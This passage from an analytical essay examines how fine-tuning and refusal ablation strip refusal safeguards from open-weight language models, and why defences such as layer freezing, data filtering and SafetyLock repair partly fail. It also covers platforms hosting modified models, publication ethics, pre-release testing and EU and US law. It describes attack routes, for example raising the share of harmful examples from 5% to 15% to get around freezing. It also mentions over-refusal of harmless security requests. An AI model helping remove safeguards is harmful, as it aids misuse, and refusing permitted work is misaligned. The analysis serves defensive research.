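According to the fifth premise, defenders cannot cancel an attacker's saving by using the same knowledge. The obvious way to try is to find the layers that refusal depends on and freeze them, but only someone who controls the training can keep them frozen. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can do this because it chooses which weights to train. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone who downloads the weights can run their own training and unfreeze any layer.

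Fine-tuning services need protection. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Careful users could also freeze layers in their own copy of an open-weight model. The freezing experiments matter for open-weight models in general because they test whether fine-tuning has to change the located layers to remove refusal.

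### Freezing a band of middle layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small band of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The researchers first compared how the model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. They then found the edges of the band by scaling the weights of some layers up or down and counting how many harmless questions the model refused (over-refusal). Such borderline refusals react to small changes in the weights, so the researchers could use the count to identify the layers refusal is sensitive to. In a 32-layer Llama 2 model, the band covered nine layers.

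The researchers then fine-tuned models with the weights in the band frozen. This preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, took less computation and kept performance on the new task. However, the training data were either ordinary instructions or examples that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The tests did not include an attacker who knew which layers were frozen and trained the others on harmful answers. There was already some reason to doubt that freezing would stop such an attacker, since Wei and colleagues had frozen two thirds of a model's weights and fine-tuning still removed most of its refusals.

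### The depth at which refusal comes back

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model with LoRA on up to 100 harmful examples. Models that had refused at least 91% of harmful requests before fine-tuning refused at most 6% after 100 examples.

To locate the damage, they used activation patching. They replaced the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream with the original model's, one layer at a time, for the request and every token of the reply.

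Restoring the stream after layer 12 of Llama 3.1 led the model to refuse at most 5% of requests. Restoring it after layer 15 raised that to between 77% and 91%, compared with 92% to 96% originally. The ranges cover three training runs, and layers are numbered from 0. Activations from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so the effect depended on the original model's processing of a harmful request.

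Lee and colleagues defined the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer ℓ for which

refusal rate when restoring at ℓ ≥ ½ × refusal rate when restoring at the last layer.

The recovery depth was layer 15 in all three runs on Llama 3.1 and layer 17 on average in another set of runs. The other models also had a clear recovery depth, which was the same on average after 50 and after 100 harmful examples. By the usual standards of interpretability, the localisation succeeded.

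The fine-tuned models could also still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe trained on the original model's activations still gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one in 75% to 99.5% of cases. Most of this ability does not come from safety training, since probes on three models that had never received any did almost as well.

### Freezing every layer up to that depth

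If refusal depended on the layers up to the recovery depth, freezing those layers should have protected it. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama 3.1, which covers both estimates of its recovery depth, and repeated the attack on the layers above. In each of the other models, they froze the layers up to that model's own recovery depth.

Lee and colleagues also froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of each model to control for the effect of training fewer layers.

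They also judged the replies by counting explicit refusals, using a list of phrases, and by running Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows the results after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal: original | Refusal: located layers frozen | Unsafe: nothing frozen | Unsafe: located layers frozen | Unsafe: control layers frozen |
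|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

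Freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the six models. The attack could train only eight of Yi's 48 layers and still removed nearly every refusal. The control did no better, with refusal rates of 7% or less.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether LoRA or their choice of layers explained the result. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 with the same layers frozen left refusal at 0% to 1%. They then froze the bands that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* gives for four of the models. Refusal ended between 0% and 19%, about the same as when they froze an equally wide band elsewhere. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which came from milder training data, but they show that the protection depends on what the customer trains on.

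### Why the two judges disagreed

In every model, Llama Guard rated fewer replies unsafe when the located layers were frozen than when nothing was, and the control had little or no such effect. The position of the frozen layers therefore affected how harmful the replies were, but not how often the model refused.

The difference comes from replies that contain no refusal phrase but give no harmful help either. Across the six models, freezing raised the share of such replies from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the partly frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it was highly illegal and unethical. The phrase list does not count this reply as a refusal, even though it gives no help with the program.

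The refusal rates therefore make freezing look somewhat worse than it was. Freezing worked best on the larger OLMo model, where the share of unsafe replies fell from about nine in ten to between a quarter and two thirds. That is still a poor safeguard, because someone who gets a safe reply can ask again.

### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the partly frozen models to see how the attack had succeeded. They also varied how many layers they froze in Llama 3.1.

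| Frozen layers | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 or later |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or later |

The damage stayed around layer 15 as long as the attack could train the layers there. Once those layers were frozen, the damage moved to layers 27 and 28.

The recovery depth had to move above the frozen layers, because those layers are identical in both models and restoring activations there changes nothing. But the damage moved further up than the nearest unfrozen layer in all six models. In Llama 3.1, restoring activations just above the frozen layers had almost no effect, and the recovery depth was about ten layers further up. In the other five models, it was two to nine layers above the frozen layers.

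Defenders can correctly locate a safeguard and still protect nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's lower layers produce a warning signal of 3 for harmful requests, its upper layers pass the signal on, and the model refuses if the signal is above 2 when it reaches the end.

- An ordinary attack trains all the layers. The lower ones now produce 0, and the upper ones subtract 0.5 from whatever they receive. Restoring the original signal halfway up gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the model refuses again, and a researcher concludes that the damage is in the lower layers.
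- The defender freezes the lower layers, which continue to produce 3. Training carries on until the upper layers subtract 1.5. Only 1.5 arrives at the end, and the model answers.

The researcher was right about the first attack, in which the upper layers did not have to change much because the changes to the lower ones were already enough. The measurements are consistent with this. When Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama 3.1, the total change to the weights shrank to 55% of its original size, but the average change to each matrix that was still trainable grew to 157%. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap between locating facts and editing them, as tracing did not identify the best layer to edit.

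Lee and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who knows which layers are frozen, but the attacker had little need for that knowledge. They ran the same kind of training on the remaining layers, and this removed refusal in a different way. Localisation did not help the defender, but the attack did not rely on it either, so the failure of freezing supports the fifth premise but not the larger claim that interpretability makes safeguards easier to remove.

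All of these attacks used one kind of training and harmful examples from one collection, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. A different attack might have a different recovery depth. That would hardly help the defender, since a company cannot know in advance which attack a customer will try.

### Accidental contamination

Freezing did work when the model was fine-tuned on only a few harmful examples. After five examples, an unprotected Llama 3.1 refused at most 5% of harmful requests. It refused 91% to 96% with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and 16% to 24% with the control layers frozen. The protection remained after ten examples but was gone after 25.

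The smaller OLMo model kept nearly all its refusals after fine-tuning on 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept between a fifth and three fifths of theirs. When Yi was trained on ten examples, freezing the control layers preserved refusals almost as well as freezing the located ones, so the benefit came mainly from training fewer layers. Lee and colleagues could not test the defense against small numbers of examples on the larger OLMo model, because five or ten examples did not remove its refusals even with no layers frozen.

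A company can reject a dataset that is entirely harmful, so it is more likely to receive harmful examples mixed with useful ones. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 on 100 examples and varied how many were harmful.

| Harmful share | Refusal: nothing frozen | Refusal: located layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The model still learned its task with the layers frozen. Its error on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, slightly higher than the 1.44 to 1.53 it reached at a 5% share with nothing frozen.

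Freezing is useful to a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident. But someone who wants to remove the refusals can add more, and raising the share of harmful examples from 5% to 15% was enough to get around the protection. A company could screen the data, which might keep the share low enough for freezing to work.

It is unclear how far the 5% figure applies to larger datasets. In a set of 100 examples, 5% is five harmful examples, the same number Llama 3.1 withstood when trained only on harmful examples, but in a set of 10,000 it is 500. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, freezing would protect only customers with small or very clean datasets.

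### Filtering the training data

A company can also use what it knows about a model's layers to decide which examples to train on. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, developed a filter called LARF for harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal. It starts by finding the layer whose scaling changes over-refusal most, much as the work on safety layers did. It then compares the activation h that each training example produces at that layer with two averages:

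score = cos(h, average for harmful answers) − cos(h, average for refusals),

where cos is the cosine similarity. An example with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3, and one with 0.5 and 0.6 scores −0.1. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

The score does pick out examples that weaken safeguards. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples from a popular collection of ordinary instructions. On one test, the attack success rate was 3.5% before training, 18.5% after training on random examples, 39% after training on the highest-scoring examples and 0% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring examples tended to be long answers written as lists. Li and colleagues suggest that training on long, detailed answers makes the model less likely to refuse because refusals are usually short.

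The filter was less effective as a defence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each of three models separately on programming, medicine and mathematics, leaving out the 2,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 examples each time. They compared this with leaving out examples at random, measuring the share of replies to harmful requests that received the worst of five grades. In four of the nine cases, the filter lowered this share by about four to six percentage points. After Qwen 2.5 was trained on programming, for example, the share was 31.5% with the filter and 37.5% with random removal. In the other five cases, the filter lowered the share by less than one point or not at all. Performance on the tasks hardly changed, and filtering a whole collection took half an hour on one processor.

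Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safeguards. A company can apply the filter to its customers' data, but someone training a private copy to remove refusal will not use it. The filter's ranking could also help an attacker choose the harmless-looking examples that most damage safeguards, though an attacker with open weights doesn't need to disguise the training data.

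### Restoring safety after training

A company could instead let customers train the model as they like and repair it afterwards. It has the weights from before and after training, so it can calculate exactly how they changed without seeing the training data. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that breaks this change into rank-one parts, as in LoRA, and removes the two largest from each matrix. In the first attacks they tried, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, while removing two random parts never raised it above 26%. However, the repair failed against an informed attacker.

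Zhu and colleagues' SafetyLock method modifies activations and resembles the truthfulness intervention that Wang and Veitch examined. Probes on the original model identify the attention heads that best separate safe replies from unsafe ones (24 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model). For each head, the difference in average activations between safe and unsafe replies gives a safety direction. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the company adds these directions to the outputs of the same heads, either while the model runs or permanently by changing its weights.

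The method relies on fine-tuning leaving the directions roughly unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that they were roughly unchanged in the head they examined most closely. Calculating the directions took two to ten minutes per original model. Adding them to a fine-tuned version took less than a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for a company with thousands of customers.

After training on openly harmful examples, 70.0% of the 8-billion-parameter model's replies received the worst harmfulness grade. SafetyLock reduced that share to 3.3%. In a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, it reduced the share from 85.5% to 1.5%, although the attack success rate, measured as the share of replies without refusal phrases, was still 16.9%. When Zhu and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on 10,000 harmful examples, its attack success rate by the same measure was 3.5% with SafetyLock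 and 62.3% without it. The model still answered 98.1% of ordinary requests, down from 99.4%.

These results are much better than those for freezing. When Zhu and colleagues combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, SafetyLock kept attack success rates between 2% and 14%. However, the attacks were easier to defend against because the people doing the fine-tuning did not know that SafetyLock would be applied afterwards, so they had no reason to move or weaken the directions it uses. The weight repair also looked good when the people doing the fine-tuning did not know it would follow.

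Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the idea, adding the original refusal direction back to fine-tuned models across several layers, but had less success. The best setting brought Llama 3.1's refusal rate back to only 37%. One setting made Qwen 2.5 refuse almost all harmful requests, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones. SafetyLock changes selected heads instead of the whole residual stream, which may explain part of the difference.

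*SLDR* (2026) tries to avoid this kind of over-refusal by applying its repair only to requests that seem harmful. It scores each request from the model's activations and, when the score suggests harm, turns on an adapter that restores selected layers. *SLDR* reports far fewer harmful replies in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with performance on the customers' tasks preserved. A company can run this switch on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out, as with any other filter.

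### One route against many

The failure of freezing illustrates a more general argument, that a person who wants to remove a safeguard needs only one route that works, whereas a defender has to close all of them. If there are five independent routes and a defender closes each with 90% reliability, the chance that all five are closed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Knowing one route in detail helps the defender only if there are few others.

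Someone with open weights has more ways to remove safeguards than someone using a fine-tuning service, who can usually change only the training data and the prompts. For example, TAR and SEAM make fine-tuning harder, but refusal ablation still worked on many models with these defences.

The number of routes is limited, though, and varies between models. Lee and colleagues froze all of the model except its last two layers, or except its last layer, during the attack. The table shows the results after training on 100 harmful examples.

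| Model | Refusal: last two layers trained | Refusal: last layer trained | Unsafe: last two layers trained | Unsafe: last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 63–71% | 45–62% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1–4% | 0–4% | 8–20% | 51–61% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 39–64% | 29–59% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 10–17% | 3–5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0–1% | 0% |

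Training a single layer removed nearly all explicit refusals in four models. The two OLMo models kept a substantial share of their refusals, and the larger one gave no unsafe replies when only its last layer was trainable. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end protected the OLMo models less well, so it mattered which layers were trainable as well as how many. Qwen stopped refusing but almost never gave a harmful answer, which for most purposes is also a success for the defender.

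The strong version of the asymmetry argument, that a remover will always find another route, is therefore false for some models under extreme restrictions. Freezing all but the last four layers still protected most refusals in the larger OLMo model (57% to 69%) but few in the smaller one (10% to 16%). When the attacker trained the first four layers instead, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the replies were unsafe. A defender who protects only the middle layers leaves the first layers open to this attack.

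Freezing nearly the whole model also limits what paying customers can teach it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training only five layers near the output lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, and training only one or two would probably lower it further. A company could accept this for customers who only want a different tone or format. For customers who want to teach the model a new skill, it would have to unfreeze more layers, which in most of these models would also let harmful training remove the refusals.

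## Publishing interpretability research and releasing model weights

People who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has modified. Researchers described refusal ablation in a 2024 paper, programmers then wrote software that automates it, and others now use that software to make and publish modified models. Understanding the paper requires some mathematics and running the software requires a suitable computer, but using a modified model takes no more skill than using the original.

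### From a paper to a download

Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose these labels, so the count misses unlabelled models and may include some that still refuse harmful requests. It also doesn't show how many people use the models, or how many uploaders used ablation instead of fine-tuning.

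Sharing a finished model saves more work than any improvement in the method. Suppose a skilled person spends ten hours making a good modified model and 1,000 people download it. That is 36 seconds of work per user. If knowing the model's internals halved the work, it would save 18 seconds per user, which would matter only if it determined whether anyone did the work at all.

A version of an open-weight model with most of its refusals removed can appear within days of the model's release. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On 31 August an American start-up began selling access to a version without most of the refusals (Wright, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards,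 One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). If Z.ai released the weights on schedule, this was about three days after their release.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, over four times as many as the largest model on which Arditi and colleagues tested ablation. The start-up says that it removed the model's refusal mechanism, which suggests that ablation can work at this size. It also says that the model's other abilities are unchanged, but this is an advertising claim, and researchers have found that ablation can noticeably damage models that reason before they answer.

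### Platform policy and paid services

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with these tasks, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October 2026 the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another modified GLM-5.3. The uploader did not advertise this one for offensive operations, but claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models advertised for attacks also stayed online. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one model.

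An uploader can easily get around a rule about a model's purpose by changing the description and leaving the weights alone. A rule about behaviour would require the platform to test thousands of models. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their policies. They also describe methods for identifying which model another was derived from, using only the weights. A platform could use these to find unlabelled copies of a high-risk model, but it would still have to test each copy, since a model's ancestry does not show whether it refuses harmful requests.

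Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing modified models on a mass scale is a different matter. This seems right, because a takedown may stop people who can't run a fine-tuning program, at least until they find the model on another host, even though it does little against those who can.

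Paid services remove a further obstacle, the cost of running the largest models, by spreading it over all their customers.

A service that runs a model on its own computers can also enforce limits that it could not enforce on a downloaded model. The start-up told Wright that its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. But in September, TechCrunch reporters found that its AI complied with requests for code to steal passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. In October, Wright reported that the start-up had launched a cheaper model, which it advertised as keeping no record of prompts or replies. Without those records, misuse would be hard to investigate.

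### Legitimate uses of models that refuse less

Security professionals have the clearest legitimate need for such models, because their work includes attacking systems with the owner's permission and their requests can look just like a criminal's. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Isaac and Gervais describe a related problem for researchers. A model that fails a security test may lack the skill, or it may have refused to use it.

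It is less clear that these users need ablation. In Isaac and Gervais' experiments, ablation helped much less with authorised security tasks than training on similar tasks did. Removing four refusal directions instead of one avoided the rise in harmful compliance, but the score on the authorised tasks still rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. A more capable model with stricter refusals might benefit more from ablation.

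A developer can also give approved users a more permissive model without publishing the weights. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its cybersecurity model more permissive in June. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai objects to this approach, arguing that advanced defensive tools should also reach open-source programmers and smaller security teams rather than stay under the control of a few companies. Registration would have to be cheap and open to small teams to answer that objection.

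### Whether to publish the findings

Before the paper on refusal ablation came out, interpretability researchers were already debating whether to publish their work. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published an essay on the question. Their main worry was that research on models' internal mechanisms might make models more capable faster than it made them safer. They concluded that no general rule would work, and proposed that researchers publish low-risk work widely but show riskier work to a few trusted people first.

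Their worry was about capabilities, not safeguards, but one can weigh the two sides in the same way. The case for withholding a finding about how models refuse has four premises:

1. The finding makes it noticeably easier to remove safeguards.
2. Other people would not soon discover it and publish it anyway.
3. Withholding it would keep it from those who would misuse it.
4. Defenders would lose less from the secrecy than attackers would.

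The first premise is weak for the refusal direction, because fine-tuning was already cheap and Arditi and colleagues expected their method to make only a marginal difference. The premise could be stronger for later findings, because a paper that describes a way around developers' defenses against fine-tuning helps attackers more as those defenses improve.

The second premise is also doubtful, because anyone with the weights can easily calculate the refusal direction, though secrecy might still have delayed them. In ordinary software security, researchers often report a flaw privately so that the developer can fix it before they publish. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have, and people who want the flaw will not install a fix. Delaying publication can protect only models that the developer has not yet released.

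As for the third premise, one capable reader can turn a paper into software that thousands can use, so withholding a finding works only if it keeps the finding from every such reader. Withholding material that is ready to use is easier. Isaac and Gervais published their measurements but withheld the modified models and the replies to harmful requests. This denied a finished model to people looking for one, while other researchers could still learn nearly as much from the paper. But such withholding is voluntary, and most people who upload modified models have chosen not to do it.

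The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. If only attackers had known about ablation, a developer might have released a model with a defence such as SEAM, believing that its safeguards would hold, when ablation usually breaks them. Publication also let researchers train models to resist ablation, but this has given only partial protection so far, so the main benefit to defenders for now is a more accurate idea of the risk.

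In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he wants a middle way between models under their developers' complete control and models with almost no restrictions. The article also quotes an opposing view from Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Flick objects to distributing modified models, and one could agree with her and still think that researchers should publish papers on how refusal works.

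### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer who publishes weights should assume that some users will remove the refusals. Before the release, the developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without them. One method of removal is not enough to find out, so a cautious estimate takes the worst result:

estimated danger = the highest level of harmful ability found after any of the removal methods tried.

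The most effective method varies between models. Fine-tuning got far more useful answers out of gpt-oss-20b than ablation did, whereas ablation worked better on Llama 3.1 with TAR. A developer who tried only one method could badly underestimate the danger.

Testing a model with its refusals removed may also underestimate the risk of releasing it, because a malicious user can go on to train the model in a dangerous skill. To test for this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code.

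The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, they may have been slightly more capable in biology but did not advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. No other major developer appears to have published such a test by July. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation but have little effect afterwards. They add that researchers have no agreed way to measure the effort an attack takes, which could be counted in training steps, computing or working time.

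Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. During the two-week delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training affects the published weights.

Outsiders showed how little that training achieved, but only after the release. Anthropic's researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) a month after the weights were due. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. It also produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.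 Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. But Z.ai had itself warned about the model's hacking skills, and the ability to attack browsers makes the missing refusals serious.

These tests matter more as open-weight models become more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly found that an earlier Z.ai model matched a closed model released four months before it, and described its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

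A developer can use the test results to estimate how much risk a release would add beyond the models people can already download. This comparison is sensible, but if each model is released because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the releases can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody considered in any single decision. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent this. The developer should also leave a margin below the limit, because people may later find better ways to modify the weights and the release is permanent.

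### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, exempts many open-weight models from some of its documentation duties, but not models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. This gives developers a reason to test modified versions of their models, though the Act does not specifically require fine-tuning or ablation tests.

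The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, from July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign it commit to making safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. That commitment is hard to keep for an open-weight model, because few safeguards have survived such attacks.

People who modify someone else's model will rarely have the same duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat them as developers of a new model only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who do it fall below the threshold.

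The United States has no comparable federal duty. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary review of new models before release, and the administration introduced a framework for it in August. Wright reports that the framework exempts all open-source models, and that no other federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the weights are public, but does not specifically require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed.
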